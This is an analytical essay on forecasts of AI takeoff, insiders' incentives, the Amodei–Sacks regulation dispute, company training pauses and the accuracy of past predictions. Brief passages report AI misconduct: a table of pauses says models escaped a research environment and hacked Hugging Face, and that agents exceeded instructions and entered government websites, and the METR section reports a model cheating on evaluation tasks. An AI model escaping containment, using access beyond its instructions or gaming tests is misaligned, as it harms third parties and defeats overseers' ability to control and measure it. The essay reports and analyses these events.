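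The reply is strongest on takeoff. Civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, had many experts on how existing AI harms civil rights, and they briefed Congress in September 2023. Few of those experts had studied whether automated research would accelerate AI progress. A government that wanted a formal model of this had to consult a small field, much of it close to the safety community.

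But a small field can be unrepresentative. People are more likely to spend years studying an intelligence explosion if they think one might happen, and academics who doubt the idea have less reason to write about it. Open Philanthropy also paid for some of the research. Governments selected these advisers because there were few other experts, but that doesn't make the advisers' expectations more accurate.

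Superforecasters, economists and sceptical computer scientists can also assess arguments about takeoff that they didn't invent, and the Safety Report's team used all three. Publishing their estimates beside those of takeoff specialists lets readers see how much the estimates depend on the choice of expert. A panel could also record each writer's probability of a fast takeoff before drafting starts. Comparing those figures with the finished text would provide direct evidence of whether a minority had shifted it.

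Governments could also employ more of their own experts, though the United States has had trouble doing so. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) warned that expected cuts might end the AI Safety Institute because most of its staff were still on probation. The think tank IFP has since urged Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year so that officials can understand and respond to automated AI research. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave CSET a total of $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

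More money would make the government less dependent on donors, but it might not bring in people with different expectations. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Burns at both OpenAI and Anthropic. As long as the people who best understand advanced models have mostly learned their skills at the companies that build them, a government that hires its own experts will often hire former insiders.

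## Whether company interests inflate insiders' claims and official reports

Hiring former insiders would move official reports closer to company opinion, but this would make the reports more accurate only if company opinion is right. Critics who say that governments understate takeoff usually assume it is. Insiders know more than outsiders about current systems, but they also stand to gain or lose from what investors, recruits and legislators believe about the next ones.

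### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Money is the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. Paying about 20 times annual revenue makes sense only if investors expect very fast growth. The idea that AI will soon help build much better AI supports that expectation, but so does the growth of Anthropic's ordinary business. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025.

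Warnings can also help a company hire. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention such practices to seem a good cultural fit. Either way, a company that talks seriously about dangerous AI attracts people who already expect it. Prestige also helps with hiring, since researchers would rather build the most important technology in history than a useful office product.

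Insiders have equally real reasons to keep quiet. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and increased opposition to new data centres. Amodei replied that the cause was a lack of trust, and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described lawmakers and White House officials who regarded outspoken AI leaders as a serious political liability. A chief executive who predicts a dangerous acceleration also invites regulation, and lawyers can quote the prediction if a model later causes harm. Governments may even limit sales of a powerful model. In June, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

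Nobody has measured which set of incentives is stronger, and the answer probably depends on the audience. Companies benefit from sounding confident about speed when they raise money and from sounding modest in court. The most convenient message for a company would be that AI is improving very fast and that this company can handle it. An intelligence explosion that nobody can control would be a much worse sales pitch. Commercial interest therefore gives insiders good reason to overstate their recent progress, but does not necessarily make them overstate takeoff.

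American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks, and holds them liable for those disclosures. Comparing the disclosures with essays and interviews by the companies' leaders would help show which claims the leaders are willing to defend.

### The dispute between Amodei and Sacks

The most prominent accusation of self-interest comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's science advisory council. In October 2025, responding to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that it was frightening governments into adopting rules that would hurt its competitors. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic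 of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things.

The argument returned in 2026. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, saying that these companies are the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to their requests that the government exempt them from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and replace product liability with an approval process. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He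 also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
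- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

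Sacks again called this regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. Many other businesses adapt small models, and each adapted model might need its own assessment. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would equal 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 40% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million.

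The calculation changes if the start-up is exempt. In the August exchange that Kahn describes, Amodei argued that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Several of the laws it supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most capable models. Whether a law helps its sponsor capture the market therefore depends heavily on which companies it exempts.

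Sacks and Anthropic disagree about this. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He estimates that the leading models use about 100 times as many operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He has a point about fixed thresholds, because a start-up that uses 10²⁴ operations today and increases its training runs fivefold a year, as the largest developers have done, would cross this one in about 17 months. Raising the threshold each year would answer much of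 this objection, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models. Safety advocates worry about small models too, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the capture theory badly. A company that wanted protection would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield compliant companies from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. This partly answers Sacks's September complaint that the companies wanted an approval process instead of liability. Amodei argues that only a legal requirement can ensure that everyone complies, because voluntary restraint fails if one competitor refuses to join.

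People who want regulation can still object to the companies' role in writing it. The journalist Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, describes Anthropic's draft bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neely, a technology consultant, observes that a regulated company tends to propose standards it can meet. Sacks is not neutral either. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering federal AI policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive investments in AI.

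Little of this bears on takeoff speed. The capture theory is about who would gain from a rule, and a company can gain from a rule and still be right about the danger it addresses. Only the proposed waiting period directly involves takeoff, since there is little reason to delay using a model for research unless it would speed the research up. The waiting period is also hard to explain as an attack on small rivals, because it would apply to companies with models much stronger than earlier ones. But the leader would keep its lead if every frontier company waited equally long.

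### Pauses and delays as evidence of belief

Actions that cost money are better evidence of belief than essays. OpenAI and Anthropic both took such actions in 2026, but each company may have had motives besides fear of what AI might do.

| Action | Stated reason | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses parts of its training for two weeks (announced in August) | Its models had escaped a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Repairing controls that had plainly failed |
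| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models (September) | Agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites | Political pressure, or a shortage of computing power |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety | Avoiding another incident around the time of a White House meeting |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (November) | Time to improve security and alignment, with no incident involved | Support for its own legislative proposals |
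| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in capabilities research (November) | An experiment with the waiting period it proposes | The same |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August and kept some of its largest training runs on hold after the two weeks. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the September pause was the second in three months. Beaumont (2026) reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

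Demand for computing power makes OpenAI's pauses harder to interpret. Early in September, while Sam Altman was discussing a coordinated pause with employees, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because of heavy use of its Astra model. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) presents the two decisions side by side. Chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers, so a pause at such a moment may cost OpenAI less than it appears to. This does not prove that OpenAI paused for commercial reasons, and a shortage of chips does not explain why it also held back a finished model.

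A pause after an incident is weak evidence of sincerity, because almost any company would have to react. If 90% of sincere companies and 70% of cynical ones would pause, an observer who starts out 50% confident that a company is sincere should rise only to 56%. A delay without an incident is stronger evidence. If 30% of sincere companies and 10% of cynical ones would delay, the same observer should rise to 75%. These percentages are made up, but they show why Anthropic's delay might count for more than OpenAI's longer list of actions.

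*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's AI Futures Project, which forecasts how automated research might unfold, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so researchers can test new methods during the six weeks and use them when pretraining begins.

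The waiting periods have larger effects in the same model. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout a takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these estimates are very uncertain. They also come from a group that expects an intelligence explosion and wants AI research paused as soon as possible.

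A delay can hurt a company a good deal without making the world much safer, so Amodei and Lifland may both be right. The harm to Anthropic matters more for judging sincerity than the effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes accepts a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The delay is also better evidence of Amodei's concern over security and alignment than of his view of takeoff. The 14-day wait is more relevant to takeoff because it is meant to slow the feedback from one model to the next.

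Spending is another test of whether insiders believe their own claims. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. A company certain of that date would presumably borrow all it could, but one that gave it a 50% chance might hold back, because ordering chips a year too early could bankrupt it. Restrained spending is therefore evidence against certainty, but not against a sincere belief that rapid progress is likely.

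Private opinion inside the companies is harder to dismiss as marketing. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees who own shares would lose money if their companies took this advice. On balance, the evidence suggests that many insiders mean what they say about danger.

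### Why sincere insiders may still be wrong

Complete honesty would add less to insiders' credibility than their defenders suppose. In a hypothetical group, 20% of people would predict a fast takeoff whatever they believed, because it helps their company, and the other 80% report their real beliefs. If a fast takeoff is coming, 60% of the honest members expect it, and if it isn't, 40% do. A randomly chosen insider would then predict a fast takeoff 68% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second. Someone who initially thought a fast takeoff had a 20% chance should raise that to about 25% after hearing one such prediction, or to 27% if they knew everyone in the group was honest.

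Removing all the dishonesty adds only two points because the honest members are not very good at telling the two cases apart. The accuracy of insiders' beliefs therefore matters more than their sincerity. Financial interest can affect what people believe as well as what they say. An engineer who has spent years on a project and holds shares in it may judge its prospects too generously without meaning to mislead. Colleagues who use the same internal models, share the same assumptions and joined for similar reasons can all make the same mistake, so a thousand signatures are far weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

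Insider opinion is most useful on things insiders can observe directly, such as how much code AI writes or whether a model has replaced a junior researcher. Insiders are extrapolating like everyone else when they predict what happens after full automation. It is reasonable to criticise an official report for omitting what insiders see, but the report is not wrong merely because it does not include their forecast as its own.

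### Ways into an official text

Companies could affect official reports by reviewing drafts, supplying data or placing people in advisory posts. Staff from five AI companies reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Anthropic has campaigned for rules that others resisted, so the companies' comments on regulation may partly offset each other. They are more likely to agree in wanting favourable descriptions of their products and in wanting to avoid stricter liability. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If Bengio's team did the same, readers could see whether companies asked for more about acceleration or less.

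Data is probably the more important route, because report writers cannot easily replace it. The published figures on Anthropic show how much the choice of figure matters. The eightfold rise in code, the staff's own estimate of a fourfold productivity gain and METR's figure of a less than twofold speed-up from AI measure different things and are compatible. But a panel that quoted only the eightfold figure would give readers a much more dramatic picture without printing anything false. The United Nations panel took this risk when it reported that developers used AI to generate 75% of new code. The UK AI Security Institute is less exposed, because its trends report relies mainly on its own tests.

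Outside evaluators reduce the problem but still depend on companies for access. Sacks questioned METR's independence in September. But in May, METR had publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, which it would be unlikely to do if it simply repeated what the company wanted. Evaluators would be easier to trust if they had long-term access that companies could not withdraw after an unfavourable report.

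Companies can also turn their own practices into the official standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and offered its own early guidelines for that documentation. These guidelines may well be sensible, since few others have run training on this scale, but an assessment that used them would judge companies by a standard that one of those companies had designed.

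Business interests can lead government advisers to play takeoff up or down. Investors who want fewer rules have as much reason to play it down as a company seeking a huge valuation has to play it up. The White House's 2025 action plan, which ignored general AI and superintelligence, came out while Sacks was the White House's AI adviser. His investments may not have caused the omission, since many people without such investments hold the same opinions, but the case shows that business influence need not make governments more alarmed about takeoff.

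### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

The 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, may be the strongest example of an official body adopting an industry framing. Its leading recommendation was for Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, which the Commission defined as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. The Commission wanted the government to offer long-term contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give AI the highest priority in defence procurement.

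These companies would have benefited. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. He defended the proposal to Reuters by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, had already predicted that the American government would start such a project before the end of the decade.

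Critics attacked the proposal on several grounds. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the Commission had little evidence that China was racing towards general AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected that AI this capable could improve itself extremely fast and that nobody knew how to control it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would react to such a project, possibly by sabotaging it.

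This case is unusual because, as Tegmark objected, the Commission accepted the insiders' view that general AI is achievable and decisive but largely left out their concern that it might run out of control. A government would then pay for acceleration without imposing the restrictions that many insiders now request, which is roughly what a purely commercial lobby would want. But the evidence of company influence is circumstantial. The Commission's task is to look for threats from China, so its members could have reached the same conclusion on their own. The industry did not have one position either, since Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, opposed the project.

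The recommendation is also poor evidence that official reports overstate takeoff speed, because it contained no forecast of how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. If anything, it overstated how confidently a government could plan to acquire general AI and use it against a rival.

### AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the insiders' expectations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of new methods from the building of products, their first use, and their spread through the economy. The pace of the later stages depends on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change. Factories, for example, gained relatively little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, with people remaining in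 charge and spending more of their working time supervising AI systems. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet.

If they are right, official reports that devote a chapter to an intelligence explosion already give the insiders too much credit. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, writing with the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Another reply, more directly relevant to takeoff, is that AI companies can use a new model for their own research on the day it is ready, without persuading other organisations to adopt it or getting laws changed. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit AI's effect on the economy, but it would not stop the companies' own research from accelerating.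 To rule that out, a sceptic has to show that part of the research process, such as running large experiments or choosing good ideas, remains slow.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with members of the AI Futures Project. That group's scenario, *AI 2027*, describes automated research leading to superintelligence within about a year. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general AI existed, and that such AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about whether that was likely, but they agreed that an intelligence explosion inside a company, hidden from the public, would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

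Sceptics also have interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are known for their book *AI Snake Oil*, and public critics of exaggerated claims would be embarrassed to have missed a real transformation. But their incomes depend much less on whether AI proves transformative than AI company shareholders' do. They are therefore useful reviewers of an official report, but no more entitled than company staff to have their forecast adopted in it.

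## Whose expectations have come closer to events

Company staff, sceptics and official panels have all made predictions whose dates have passed or are close. No takeoff has happened, so the checkable predictions are about the pace of progress: the length of tasks AI can complete, the amount of code it writes, its test scores and the money it earns.

### The Safety Report's projection

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues projected that, if trends continued, AI agents would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and on tasks lasting days by 2030. The comparable METR figures are therefore its 80% horizons. Its better-known 50% horizons are roughly four to ten times as long for recent models, so using them would exaggerate the projection's error. The figures below come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed them in October 2026.

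| Model | Release | 80% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 49 minutes | 21–105 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 66 minutes | 32–132 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 70 minutes | 27–170 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 90 minutes | 52–159 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3.1 hours | 1.6–6.7 hours |

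AI progress has already outpaced the first part of the projection. If the 80% horizon had been half an hour at the start of 2026 and had then doubled every seven months, as the Safety Report assumed, it would have reached 3.1 hours around July 2027. Mythos Preview reached that level about 15 months sooner. Even 1.6 hours, the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview, would not have been reached until about December 2026. Part of the error was that the starting point was too low, since GPT-5.2 had already reached 66 minutes on METR's revised tasks.

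The part about days-long tasks remains open. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no success rate. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the usual ratio would put the 80% horizon between 4 and 10 hours, or about a day's work at most. But the projection for 2030 will probably also prove too slow. Even if the 80% horizon doubled only every seven months from its April 2026 level of 3.1 hours, it would reach 16 hours, or two working days, by about September 2027.

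These figures are uncertain because the tests are running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50% horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to automated research were also getting harder to measure.

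The projection looks far less cautious when compared with how agents perform on real work in AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their agents' performance on research tasks inside the companies. He estimated from other benchmarks, not from a METR measurement, that the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 26.7 hours on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes on real research tasks.

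Some of that difference may come from the tasks. If a fifth of what researchers ask for is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. But METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The Safety Report therefore underestimated progress on the kind of task it was projecting, but a reader who applied the projection to ordinary research work would have expected too much.

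### Dated predictions by insiders

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In June 2026, a headline in The Decoder put the share above 90%. The 90% prediction was thus about nine months late even at Amodei's own company, and he had not limited it to Anthropic. The weaker claim that AI would write most code has come true inside the companies that build AI.

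People remember this prediction partly because it missed its date, so it would be unfair to judge all insiders by it. The table adds other predictions whose dates have passed. It includes the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and because its many dated numbers make it harder for critics and admirers to remember only the ones they choose.

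| Prediction | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | The best measured 80% horizon on software tasks was about an hour | Miss, too fast |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, June 2025: systems that can work out novel insights will probably arrive | 2026 | AI solved hundreds of open mathematics problems | Hit |
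| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had met the goal | Hit, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| *AI 2027*: an 80% horizon of about 4 hours | End of 2025 | 66 minutes | Miss, too fast |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | August 2025 | About 75%, and 81% by the end of the year | Miss, too fast |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of $38 billion at the largest AI company | September 2026 | About $65 billion at Anthropic | Miss, too slow |

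OpenAI met its research-intern goal, but by a generous standard. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but set no minimum success rate. The November instalment examined where OpenAI's agents were still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. A person with that record might still be a useful intern, but a supervisor would have to check everything. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

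The miss on time horizons shows how much a forecast's score depends on when someone calculates it. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter in a LessWrong thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027* and doubted that any model would reach eight times that horizon that year. None did in 2025, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview's horizon was more than seven times GPT-5's, so the scenario's number was only a little over four months early.

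Benjamin Todd (2026), co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Amodei's 90% forecast fits this rule, since the later end of his range was six months and the share passed 90% after about 15. Todd also cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. The project is rating its own scenario favourably, but the dated numbers above broadly support its estimate.

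### What forecasting studies found

Selective memory is less of a problem in studies that asked many people the same questions in advance. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed one such survey, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
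| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
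| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Three times too high |

Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. Epoch AI notes that these views are common in the safety community. The respondents overestimated public concern, but their benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate or too low, and they badly underestimated revenue. This suggests that people with such views do not routinely exaggerate AI progress.

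Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected them later. A person can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about their consequences. Epoch AI adds that RE-Bench tasks are much cleaner than real research, which involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once, so the near-perfect RE-Bench forecast does not show that anyone can predict when AI will automate research.

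In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has also underestimated the pace of change on most of the questions Todd reviewed. Most participants expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Participants expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd, who is on the panel and was more optimistic than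 most, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September.

Academic forecasts were even less accurate on mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, though formal validation may take years.

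On these questions, superforecasters and academics underestimated progress the most, AI specialists came closer, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and had argued in March 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030. He also relied mostly on benchmarks and revenue, where surprises have been large. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

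### Why one event cannot settle who was right

The Brier score, (p − outcome)² for a stated probability p, takes account of how confident a forecaster was. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Epoch AI's respondents answered three questions of this kind, on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. They said 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three levels. Their average score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time.

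The pilot study's forecasts of 8% and 20% for a threefold acceleration cannot be scored until 2029. The possible scores are already known:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (superforecasters) | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| 20% (AI forecasting experts) | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Whether or not the acceleration happens, the group with the worse score could easily be the better forecasters. If the true chance is 20%, as the experts forecast, there is still an 80% chance that the acceleration won't happen and the superforecasters, who forecast 8%, will get the better score. An observer who starts undecided between the two forecasts should become only 53% confident in the 8% forecast if the acceleration doesn't happen, and 71% confident in the 20% forecast if it does.

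Many similar questions would separate them. If 20% were the right probability every time, it would take about 40 independent questions before the evidence typically favoured the experts by 20 to 1, but real questions are seldom independent. Todd attributes many of his errors to a single uncertainty. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If results on ten benchmarks all beat the forecast, they may therefore reflect only one mistake. This is a reason for caution about the optimists' good record in 2025 and 2026, since a few years of slower progress could reverse the ranking.

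### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The published part of METR's study of Anthropic relies mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

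The estimate depends on the method. Other analyses gave values between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the next year. News reports often simplified the result. AP (2026), for example, introduced it as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, although METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks.

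Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's evaluators report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. They add that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic reported less acceleration from AI publicly than it did privately. Its public August risk report described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"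 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by better researchers choosing the better model. But the pilot used only one task, which had a clear measure of success, and it compared two models, so it does not measure how much either speeds up work compared with using no AI.

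In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 recruited experts on each task. This bears on one of the main doubts about automated research, that AI can run experiments but can't choose good ones.

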